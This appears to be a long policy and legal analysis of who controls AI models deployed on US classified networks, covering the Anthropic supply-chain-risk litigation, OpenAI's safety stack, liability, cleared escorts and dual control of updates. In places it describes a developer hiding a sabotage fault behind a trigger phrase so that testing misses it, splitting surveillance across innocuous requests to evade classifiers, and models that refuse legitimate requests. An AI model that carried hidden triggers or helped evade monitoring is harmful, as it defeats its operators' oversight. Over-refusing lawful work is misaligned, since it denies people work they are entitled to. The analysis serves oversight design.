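The second statute, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used. Challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

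At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the concern about a real-time "kill switch" and said the department still had a model it could not predict, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer put more weight on trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

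The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, in an opinion by Katsas. The difference in wording between the statutes mattered greatly. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", friend or enemy, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply malice, like the words before it. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the company's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

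The majority could therefore uphold the designation without finding that Anthropic had any access to deployed models. As a legal note published by Mondaq explains, it was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude might constrain the department's operations. The majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That argument is less convincing for Claude Gov, because the department must accept each new model before it runs.

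The two courts also disagreed about whether a hearing would have made a difference. Lin thought that with advance notice, Anthropic could readily have corrected the department's mistake about live access. The D.C. Circuit majority called the missing steps harmless because the secretary would have decided the same way. Lin's conclusion makes sense if the fear was that Anthropic had live access, since the company could disprove that. The majority's conclusion makes sense if the fear was about how future models would behave, because no company can prove at a hearing that its next model will always do what the customer wants.

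The courts reached opposite findings on free speech from much the same record. The majority accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. It excused the lack of process before the department acted partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented. Accounts of her written reasons give little detail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a risk, but that was the majority's view, so the summary probably omits a "not".

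Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

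For now both rulings stand. The department can't enforce the section 3252 designation or the wider boycott, but it can exclude Anthropic's products under section 4713. A contractor has to remove them only if a contracting officer orders it in writing, according to Mondaq, and the ban covers work on that contract. So an integrator could in principle use Claude for its own accounting while removing it from the platform it runs for the army.

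### What the developer still controls after it loses access

The two courts disagreed about the law, but neither found that Anthropic could access a deployed Claude Gov model. Both treated training as a possible source of influence that the customer's tests might or might not catch. For anyone choosing a staffing arrangement, the most useful technical lesson of the case is probably that operation by the host removes the developer's live access but not its influence through training.

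The influence can be quite innocent, as when training makes a model refuse legitimate questions and the host's staff can't reliably cure it. Deliberate sabotage is less likely, but harder to find. If a fault appears in a fraction q of prompts, and the host tests N prompts chosen at random from ordinary use, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If a fault appears in one prompt per 100,000, a test of 5,000 prompts has just under a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The host would need about 300,000 test prompts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If a million people each sent one prompt a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by tying it to a phrase that testers would never think to type. Lin was right that the government had offered no evidence against its own tests, but her ruling is weak evidence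 that the tests would catch a carefully hidden fault.

This limit applies to every closed model. Adding a second model from a different developer helps because two companies are unlikely to have trained the same fault into their models, but it also doubles the testing required.

The host has one strong defence, which is to decline updates. By keeping a model it has tested and used for a year, it can limit the developer's influence to what it was on the day of delivery. A developer that later became hostile could not alter that copy, though the model's faults would also remain.

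The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is awkward for developers that want their own staff on site. If the law depends on a company's ability to arrange, operate or control the product, it covers a developer that runs the safety stack more clearly than one that hands over the weights and leaves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would be a supply chain risk if it said it would cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A secretary still has to choose to designate a company, and there is no sign that anyone plans to use the law against OpenAI. But a developer deciding whether to send operators could reasonably treat the court's reading as a reason to keep fewer powers.

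### Why the department accepted OpenAI's discretion

The department accused Anthropic of having a power over deployed models that Anthropic did not have. In the same days, it reached an agreement that let OpenAI keep "full discretion" over a safety stack that can block requests. No published departmental document explains this choice. Several explanations are possible, some with more evidence than others.

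The best-documented point is that the department cared mainly about contract terms. Hegseth's January memo was about the terms on which the department could use AI, and Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic wanted terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". OpenAI accepted the lawful-use formula and added its limits on surveillance and weapons alongside it. The D.C. Circuit majority also found that the refusal of a contract term had caused the designation.

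Some evidence also counts against this explanation. In the California case, the government wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped by accepting the terms on 27 February. If the danger did not depend on the contract, it would seem to apply to OpenAI's models as well.

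Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", which implies that the department accepted it because it would rarely interfere. In the same internal memo, which leaked in early March, he claimed that the department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting the president and for supporting AI regulation. The memo shows what Amodei believed, and he was a competitor writing on the day his company lost a major customer. Only data on how often OpenAI's classifiers block real military requests could settle the first claim, and neither OpenAI nor the department has published that data.

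Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic and wanted to make an example of it, which gives the second claim some support. But her finding doesn't explain why the government gave another company such wide discretion over filters.

Timing probably mattered as well. The department was about to lose its main model on classified networks and needed another, with a war days away. It may therefore have accepted terms it would otherwise have disputed. It could also have reasoned that filters do little harm when several suppliers are available, because an analyst could try another model if one refused a request. Michael has since said that depending on a single model was a mistake. Both explanations are plausible inferences from the dates and his later remarks, but no document shows that officials reasoned this way in February.

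Of these explanations, the contract term has the most support as a condition OpenAI had to meet. It is unknown whether the department also examined what OpenAI's control of the safety stack would mean in an emergency. The public evidence is consistent with officials having thought carefully about who could forbid a use, and much less about who could block one.

### How long it took to leave Claude

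A customer that can replace a supplier quickly has less to fear from the supplier's power. The department's move away from Claude is the only large public test of this on classified networks.

Agencies could cut off access to Claude quickly. Within hours of the president's order, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had no Anthropic models in its systems. The agencies had mostly used the models for general office work, and some switched them off before they knew what depended on them. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

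Classified military work took much longer. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved. By then the department had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all its activities with Anthropic. At the average pace since March, the last tenth would have taken another three weeks, just past that deadline. In most migrations, though, people leave the hardest systems until last.

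The 90 per cent figure deserves some caution because it came from the official who had argued for removing Anthropic, and it is unclear whether it counts users, systems or volume of requests. The court rulings also make the timetable harder to establish. Lin suspended the orders on 26 March but allowed the department to change suppliers, and the second designation remained in force throughout. Some organisations may have waited to see who would win. The NSA's reported exemption for Mythos also complicates the count. Lin noted that the government was discussing further work with Anthropic on that model while defending the ban.

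A department with a presidential order, several willing replacements and a large budget needed more than six months to move most of its classified work. As a rough estimate, a smaller agency under less pressure would need about as long or longer.

The financial cost is harder to estimate. Trade associations told the California court that their members, who build Claude into products for the government, needed to "reengineer" those products. Testing each replacement model and rewriting the standing instructions also cost money. Anthropic did estimate its own losses. It expected the full measures to cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

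Host operation probably made the departure easier. Claude Gov kept running on contractors' platforms during the phase-out, and the department did not need Anthropic's staff to run it day to day. Hegseth nevertheless ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the president threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered several times to help with a transition.

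A similar break with OpenAI could go differently. The department would lose the people who maintain the safety stack, perhaps on the first day, and would have to choose between running the model with ageing classifiers, running it without them, and shutting it down. Whether the contract allows any of these is not public. But host operation did not make the move from Claude quick. Most of the delay presumably came from the applications, habits and approvals that had developed around one model. Those would exist no matter who employed the administrators.

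### Customers outside the United States

A US clearance means that the American government has vetted an engineer for its own purposes. Allies can agree to recognise each other's clearances, but an American clearance does little to reassure a German ministry that worries about American access to its secrets. Foreign customers must also consider what the US government might order a developer to do. In February 2026 it cut off a domestic supplier within hours and threatened to compel it to provide services. It could presumably put similar pressure on a company to stop serving a foreign customer.

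Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have dealt with this mainly by controlling the site. In May 2025 BWI, the state-owned company that runs their computer systems, announced that it would install Google's air-gapped cloud in its own data centres. BWI is therefore the likely operator, but Google's scheme would also allow Google or a partner to supply the infrastructure operators, and the contract is not public. The announcement concerned cloud computing in general. If the Bundeswehr runs a Gemini model there, Google will have trained it and will supply its successors, but BWI can keep the existing copy running if relations with the United States deteriorate. Over several years, BWI would miss Google's security patches and new models.

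OpenAI for Germany is a service for the civilian public sector that SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 for launch in 2026. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, hosts it in Germany on Microsoft Azure technology. A German company therefore runs the machines day to day, but OpenAI trains the models and Microsoft develops the underlying platform. Either American company could withhold updates, and a German official would need to know how long Delos could manage without them. It is also unclear who adjusts the safety stack. If OpenAI keeps the discretion it claims in its American agreement, German operators could be maintaining filters whose rules OpenAI wrote.

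France has gone furthest towards keeping all four powers in one country. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, for AI that would run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. The public terms don't establish whether AMIAD's staff or Mistral's engineers hold the administrator accounts on each system. Who holds them matters less than it would with an American supplier, because French authorities can vet either group and French law governs both employers.

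Mistral still decides how to train its models, so the ministry depends on a private company's choices much as the Pentagon does. But the ministry has more ways to influence those choices, as a major customer and as part of the government that regulates the company. Mistral has also published the weights of some of its models, and nobody can withdraw those versions from a customer that already has a copy. To get this independence, the ministry relies on a single national supplier, whose best model may not be as good as the best American one for a given task.

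## Who answers when something goes wrong

A commander can investigate and punish a soldier who misconfigures a server. If a developer's engineer makes the same mistake, the commander can bar the engineer from the system and complain to the company, but only the company can dismiss its employee.

The table compares three failures under each arrangement. In the first two, the person at fault works for whoever operates the model. In the third, a government user breaks the contract's limits. The entries are inferences from general rules because the contracts are not public.

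| Failure | Operator | Who investigates | Who can discipline or remove the person | Who bears most of the loss | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies out the weights | Developer's engineers | FBI and host, with the developer's cleared security staff | Developer can dismiss; host can bar | Developer | Host's access logs and the developer's staff records |
| | Host staff | FBI and host | The agency, or the contractor that employs the person | Developer | Host's access logs, which the developer may never see |
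| A filter change blocks a lawful task | Developer's engineers | Host, with the developer's help | Developer can dismiss; host can bar | Host | Developer's change record and the host's logs |
| | Host staff | Host | The agency or contractor | Host | Host's change record and logs |
| A user breaks the contract's limits | Developer's engineers | Host or an inspector general, if an engineer reports it | Host | People harmed by the use, and the developer's reputation | Flagged prompts and the engineer's report, probably classified |
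| | Host staff | Host or an inspector general, if someone else reports it | Host | The same | Host's logs, if they keep the text |

### The rules for contractors on a government site

The regulation on facility clearances, 32 CFR Part 117, also requires a cleared developer to report adverse information about its own cleared employees, including its engineers. If classified information goes missing, the developer must start an inquiry at once, tell the government, and later report who was responsible. It must also tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. Part 117 does not require the host to tell the developer when a civil servant mishandles the weights, so a developer that wants to know has to negotiate for that notice.

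Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions, such as commanding troops, directing intelligence operations or setting agency policy. Installing a classifier is ordinary technical work, but an engineer who refuses to unblock an urgent request because the operation seems unwise comes much closer to making a government decision. The developer could reply that it merely sells a product with limits and that the officer making the request is free to use another. No well-known ruling applies the subpart to an AI filter, so the question remains unsettled.

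The FAR also generally prevents officials from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were government employees. An agency usually needs specific legal authority to buy "personal services", in which officials continuously direct the worker. Warning signs include working on site, using government equipment and staying for more than a year, and a forward-deployed engineer could easily show all three. Officials therefore tell the company what result they need, and the company directs its employee. For example, an officer can ask the engineer on duty to restore yesterday's filter, but can't insist unless the contract already requires it.

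These rules may not all apply, because the department often buys AI through "other transactions", agreements exempt from most of the FAR. OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 was one. It is not public whether the classified agreement of 2026 is another. If it is, the two sides could have written their own terms on disputes, liability and termination.

### When someone copies the weights

If an administrator copies a model's weights onto a drive and takes it home, the host can immediately suspend their access, whoever employs them. A developer or integrator can usually dismiss its own employee within days. An agency must normally give a civil servant 30 days' notice, though it can shorten the notice period when it suspects a serious crime. The developer cannot discipline the host's staff.

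The developer may also struggle to find out what happened. Security staff ordinarily treat any drive that has been connected to a classified machine as classified, even if it contains only commercial weights. This gives the government a strong reason to investigate and prosecute, but it may prevent the developer's uncleared experts from examining the recovered drive or the access logs. A developer can prepare by making different tiny, harmless changes to each customer's copy. If the weights later appear on the internet, it can tell which site they came from without the host's records.

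When a frontier model is stolen, the developer bears most of the loss. If the thief was its own engineer, it can sue the engineer, who probably couldn't pay what the model is worth. If the thief was a government employee, the developer could try several other claims, each with a serious weakness.

The simplest claim is against the employee. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a company to sue someone who steals its trade secrets, and model weights probably qualify if the company has taken reasonable care to keep them secret. The company could also sue a rival that knowingly bought the stolen weights, but the Act does not allow it to sue the United States.

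The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against the government for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. An administrator who steals weights to sell them is probably acting outside that work, so the government would deny responsibility. The developer could argue instead that supervisors negligently left the weights unguarded. The government is immune for many policy choices, such as how much to spend on guards, so the developer would have a stronger case if it could show that someone broke a mandatory rule. There is some precedent for holding the government to its duty of secrecy. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit let a drug company pursue a claim under the Act after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's trade secrets on its website. But the agency itself disclosed those secrets, and theft by a dishonest employee is a harder case.

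The Tort Claims Act also excludes independent contractors. If the thief worked for an integrator or a company that manages a national laboratory, the developer would have to sue that company, perhaps under an agreement that caps its liability.

A developer might also argue that the government has taken its property and owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. The argument fits a case in which officials deliberately copied the weights for another supplier, but it fits poorly if a rogue administrator stole them, because the government didn't authorise the theft.

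A contractual promise of confidentiality is probably the developer's best protection, because it can make the government responsible for keeping the weights safe whatever the thief's motive. Its value depends on the wording. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department wants rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the original contractor. A host with such rights may be allowed to make copies, and the developer would need to show that a particular copy was not permitted. A developer that supplies its model through an integrator usually has no contract with the government, so it may need the integrator to bring the claim on its behalf against the integrator's own customer.

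Even a successful claim might recover little, because the developer still has its original and has to prove how much money it lost because of the theft. The US Navy once installed a German company's graphics software on hundreds of thousands of computers, far more than it had bought licences for. The company sued for copyright infringement and sought tens of millions of dollars, but the court awarded $154,400, based largely on how much the Navy had used the software. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program sets their values automatically and US copyright requires a human author.

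Secrecy can also stop a court from deciding who was right. Trope mentions the A-12, a stealth aircraft whose contractors the department dismissed for default in 1991. The contractors replied that the government had withheld secret knowledge they needed. The government said that litigating this defence would expose state secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they were before the suit, so neither got the money it claimed. A developer whose evidence is in classified logs could also spend years paying legal fees without getting a decision.

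### When a filter change blocks a lawful task

Suppose a new classifier, meant to stop users from making nerve agents, starts blocking medics who ask how to treat soldiers exposed to them. It takes four hours for anyone to restore the old version.

If the developer runs the safety stack and a classifier change causes a delay, the host can investigate but must rely on the developer, the company under investigation, to explain why the classifier changed and who approved it. If host staff made the change, they have the evidence but might be investigating themselves. If an integrator's employee made it, the host can examine the system, but only the integrator can discipline the employee.

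The host bears most of the loss in either arrangement. Under the FAR's standard terms for commercial products, a supplier doesn't usually pay for the wider consequences of a defect in something the government has accepted, unless it gave an express warranty. The host could demand a repair or perhaps withhold payment, but it could not normally make the developer pay for a failed mission.

The more realistic penalty is a bad performance record. Trope describes how contracting officers assess each supplier at least once a year and how other officials consult these assessments when awarding new contracts. The assessments are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer could lose future work over a blocked request without the public learning of the failure.

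A soldier generally can't sue the government for an injury connected to military service, and might sue the developer instead. Contractors have a defence if they built equipment to reasonably precise specifications that the government approved. That defence looks weaker for a company that claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, as OpenAI does, because the company chose the filter's rules itself. How the defence would apply here is untested, but a developer's lawyers may see the risk as a reason to let the host approve each change.

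### When an engineer sees a forbidden use

The third failure puts the developer's engineer in the most difficult position. Suppose an engineer who reviews flagged prompts finds a long series of requests that appear to track Americans. The developer pays the engineer's salary and may have promised shares in the company. The government granted the engineer's clearance and required the engineer to sign a lifelong secrecy agreement.

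The engineer can report the matter to people with the right clearance and a need to know, such as a cleared supervisor or the contracting officer. The engineer can also go to an inspector general, a government department's internal watchdog, or to Congress through routes protected by law. A federal statute protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals by their employer if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law connected with a contract. It may not protect someone who reports a use that breaks the contract but not the law. The statute also excludes intelligence agencies, whose contractors' staff rely on other protections.

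The engineer can't describe the prompts to an uncleared chief executive. Even the message "they are breaking the contract" might reveal something classified if the executive knows which unit the engineer supports. The developer's cleared senior manager may have no need to know about the operation. If the manager learns the details, the rest of the board may still have to decide whether to end a major contract on the word of a colleague who can't explain why.

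The engineer's interests could also discourage a report. Losing the customer might reduce the value of the engineer's shares, and the host can end the posting by withdrawing access. An engineer on a site with several suppliers may also learn how rival models perform, which would help the developer's sales team. The FAR has rules against such conflicts of interest, and hosts commonly require promises not to pass on other companies' information. These measures depend heavily on the engineer's honesty, because it is hard to check what a person remembers.

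Personal conscience also influences what employees do. Trope recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google kept to its contract but later declined to seek follow-on work. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned over the risks of surveillance and autonomous weapons (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). They could all argue in public because the issues were already public, but an engineer who resigned over a classified prompt could not say what it was.

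If host staff run the model, none of the developer's employees are there to see how it is used. The integrator's administrators may see the prompts, but they may not know the developer's limits on use, and their employer wants to keep the customer. A soldier or civil servant who notices a breach of the developer's usage policy can go to an inspector general, but people outside the developer have less reason to consider such a breach important.

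### Testing OpenAI's promise to verify its limits

OpenAI says its deployment will let it "independently verify" that the department does not cross its limits. This is a strong claim, because OpenAI would have to know what happens before and after a request as well as what the request contains.

The ban on domestic surveillance, for example, covers "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking. A classifier screening a request to find patterns in the movements of 400 phones can't determine from the request whether the owners are Americans, how the department obtained the data or what the analyst intends to do with the answer. If an integrator's software has replaced names with numbers, even a careful human reviewer may see nothing suspicious. Someone could also divide a large surveillance project into thousands of harmless-looking requests.

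Whether a use breaks the limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions depends on what people do with the model's answer. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require a copy on the weapon. This is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could rank targets and pass the list to other software, and the classifier would not detect whether an officer had reviewed it.

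The rule that the department's intelligence agencies may not use the service is easier to check, because OpenAI could see which organisation each account belongs to. But it couldn't detect an NSA analyst asking a colleague elsewhere to submit a question.

The volume of requests is another problem. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day and ten of those requests break the contract. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 1,009 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 50 hours, or the full shifts of six or seven researchers. The researchers would still need facts from outside the system to decide many of the cases.

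OpenAI's staff also depend on the department for their clearances, their accounts and permission to discuss what they find. The department can choose another supplier's model for sensitive work, and OpenAI would then see none of that work. OpenAI can therefore detect some obvious misuse of its own model, which is more than Anthropic could do with Claude Gov, but it can't establish that nobody has crossed the limits.

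The limits may also be less fixed than OpenAI suggests. The company says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published extract gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which supports that reading. But it also permits all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law" and mentions human control wherever department policy "requires" it, without dating the law or the policy. Unless an unpublished clause settles the point, the department's lawyers could argue that these phrases refer to whatever law and policy are in force at the time.

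OpenAI says that if it found a violation, it could terminate the agreement "as with any contract". However, Trope notes that the FAR's standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute ends, and a contractor that stops work risks being in breach itself. The standard wording covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which may not include a complaint that the government has broken its promises. Agencies can use a stricter version that also covers disputes "relating to" the contract. OpenAI has not published the wording of its clause, and whether it could leave at once may depend on which version applies, or on different terms if the agreement is an "other transaction".

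Termination would probably come too late to prevent the use that prompted it, and would not by itself erase a copy on a government cloud. The May announcement included seven other companies, so the department could move the forbidden work to one of them. The threat of termination may still deter officials who value OpenAI's models, but the company would struggle to explain to the public, or to the next supplier, what had gone wrong.

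### Anthropic's question about the Venezuela raid

Anthropic's question to Palantir was about the US capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude in the operation. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) reported only that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, and judged that it "played no meaningful role" in the capture.

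The government says that Anthropic questioned this use. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude was part of the raid (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In Albergotti's account, the subject came up at a regular meeting between the companies soon afterwards. The Palantir executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved. Alarmed, the executive told the Pentagon.

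Emil Michael later described his reaction on a podcast. Ma reports that he feared a guardrail or refusal might stop the software in "the next fight like this one" and took the concern to Hegseth. The fear had some basis, because Claude's training might have led it to refuse a request. But an executive's question is poor evidence that such a refusal was coming.

Anthropic called this account "false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that the company had not discussed the matter with partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". When Hegseth raised it on 24 February, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed concerns to Palantir or gone beyond ordinary working conversations, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). These denials don't rule out that the raid came up in conversation, and the main disagreement is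 over whether anyone from Anthropic objected to the raid.

The lawsuit did not resolve that. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer said the executive had questioned whether it was right to use the technology, but that the question itself was unsuitable for the public record. The lawyer also said the question concerned an ongoing operation, whereas Albergotti places it after the raid. Anthropic's lawyer replied that even if the government's version were correct, nobody had tried to interfere. This account of the hearing comes from Parloff's (2026) live notes on *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which are not a transcript.

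The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not show whether the question concerned Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. The court treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the department acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to this use. The public evidence of disapproval is therefore mainly one Palantir executive's impression, as officials relayed it. That impression may have been accurate, but outsiders can't check it.

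Even a cleared Anthropic engineer who found the answer in the logs might have been forbidden to tell the executive. A contract could name an official for the developer to ask and list the questions that official must answer, if only with a yes or no. Without those terms, the developer has to rely on the integrator, and Palantir had good reason to report the conversation to its most important customer.

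### Outside scrutiny and military authority

One argument for having the developer's staff on site is that the department has power over its own people. An officer who objects to a use of the model may be risking their career, and the person who ordered that use may control the logs. The developer's engineer has a different employer and understands the model well enough to notice, for instance, that a harmless-looking instruction makes it sort people by religion. Knowing that an outsider might read a prompt may also discourage a careless user from typing it.

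Military officials object that suppliers should not decide how the Pentagon uses technology in an operation. Axios reports that Hegseth told Amodei he would not let a company object to individual uses. The government's lawyer likewise said in July that an executive should not question how and why the military used the company's product. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss an engineer at OpenAI. The engineer may also know only part of the operation and mistake a lawful task for a forbidden one.

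Albergotti compares an AI developer with the maker of a fighter jet, which warns pilots about the plane's limits but doesn't make them promise to respect those limits. He also cites Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off his company's Starlink satellite service during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation. Accounts of Musk's conduct differ, but the danger is that one executive's view of a war could decide whether soldiers can communicate. The aircraft comparison is weaker for surveillance, because a pilot has every reason to heed a warning that protects him, while limits on surveillance protect people who don't know that anyone is using the system on them.

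The objection that the developer's engineers are unelected also applies to employees of integrators and cloud providers, who already work near military decisions. These employees attract less criticism because their companies usually don't claim a right to restrict lawful uses. Palantir avoids claiming such a right on principle, by Albergotti's account.

It matters a great deal whether the developer's engineer can only report a suspected breach or can also block the request. A report to an inspector general leaves the decision with public officials, who can find out whether the use was lawful and whether the engineer misunderstood it, but the report may come too late to help a person under surveillance. A block takes effect immediately, but a mistaken one could leave a medic without an answer, and the engineer who imposed it would be accountable mainly to a private employer.

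## Arrangements that divide the work between employers

Whether the developer or the host runs the model, one employer's staff may be able to copy the weights or change a filter without anyone else's agreement. A customer can reduce that power by having somebody watch the work, requiring a second employer's consent, building machines that nobody can log in to, or moving the developer's experts onto the government payroll. Apart from Los Alamos, most of the evidence comes from government systems that don't run frontier models.

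### Cleared escorts for engineers without clearances

In July 2025 ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the defence department's cloud systems. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft responded by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who entered commands on the engineers' behalf. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which is sensitive but not classified.

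An engineer in China opened a support ticket, and an escort in the United States picked it up. They met on a Teams call, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as a firewall update, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system with little inspection. At Insight Global, one of the staffing companies that supplied escorts, a team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

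Insight Global advertised the escort job at pay from $18 an hour. Applicants needed a secret-level clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required. One escort told ProPublica that people got the job "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers", and that the work varied too much for anyone to learn it all. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had helped build the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, but he thought the range of systems such a script could disrupt was limited.

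Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems and that escorts received specific training. It also had automated code reviews and an internal check called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviewed requests. Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't tell how far the check made up for the escorts' lack of skill. It is also not known whether any engineer abused the arrangement. The Pentagon investigated but told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether it had found anything.

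Microsoft also said the government had approved the practice. The security plan it submitted in February 2025 described escorted access about two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages. According to ProPublica, the plan didn't mention that the engineers might be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to an outside assessor it hired under the normal federal procedure, but not directly to federal officials.

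Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the first report. The Defense Department said Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and required a third-party audit of the code the engineers had submitted. In September the department changed its rules for cloud suppliers, ProPublica reported. Staff from adversarial countries may no longer work on its systems, and escorts for other foreigners "must be technically qualified" in whatever they give access to. Logs must name the escort and the foreign worker and record the commands.

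A law signed in December wrote the ban into statute. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) says the ban applies even when an American supervises the work. It describes the ban as covering citizens of countries such as China and Russia, while Nextgov/FCW's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes it as covering people physically located there. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under the first description but not the second.

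The escorts' clearances showed that the government trusted them with secrets, but did not show that they could recognise a harmful command. An unskilled escort can still stop an engineer from opening a customer's files, end a session that looks wrong, and provide what Erickson called "a recording and a witness". Experts can study the recording later, which may be good enough if the host can undo whatever the engineer did. A recording is little help if the engineer copied a model's weights, because nobody can get the copy back.

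AI developers may be tempted by escorting because many of their specialists are foreign nationals who can't get a US clearance. An ordinary systems administrator could supervise some of their work quite well. She would notice a command that copies a terabyte to a new drive, even if she knew nothing about how the model was trained. But a classifier is largely a file of numbers, and even an expert can learn very little from reading it about which prompts it will block, so somebody has to test it before it goes live.

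Even before the scandal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, had recommended "technically qualified" escorts for on-site maintenance. But there seems to have been no way to check whether the escorts were competent. A host could test them by inserting harmless but forbidden commands into escorted sessions and counting how many they stop. Escorts who stop only two out of 20 are inadequate, even if they have training certificates.

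### A filter update under dual control

Dual control requires two people for a sensitive action, here one from each employer. For a frontier model, the obvious division has the developer hold the decryption keys and sign releases, while the host holds the machines and approves changes. This prevents the developer from installing anything by itself and the host from altering what it installs.

Suppose bomb-disposal teams complain that a filter blocks their questions about fuses. An update might go like this:

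1. Host staff write unclassified versions of the blocked questions and send them to the developer.
2. The developer's engineers retrain the classifier and test it. A colleague who did not do that work signs the file cryptographically.
3. Host staff carry the file across the air gap and check the signature.
4. They run the classifier on a test machine against their own prompts, including classified ones, and against requests it should still block.
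5. A host official who did not run the tests reads the results and adds the host's signature.
6. The serving machine checks both signatures, loads the file and records who signed it.

The old classifier stays on the machine. Since both sides have already approved it, either should be able to restore it without the other's approval, unless it has a known security fault.

This procedure depends on the machine enforcing the rule. On an unprotected server, an administrator with full rights can turn off the signature check and install anything, or ignore the filter and copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing makes that much harder, because a server with altered software fails its attestation check and doesn't get the key.

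Dual control also does little to keep prompts confidential. An engineer who reviews flagged requests can't wait for a second person to approve reading each one, and can later repeat what they remember outside the facility without anyone's approval.

### An emergency at night

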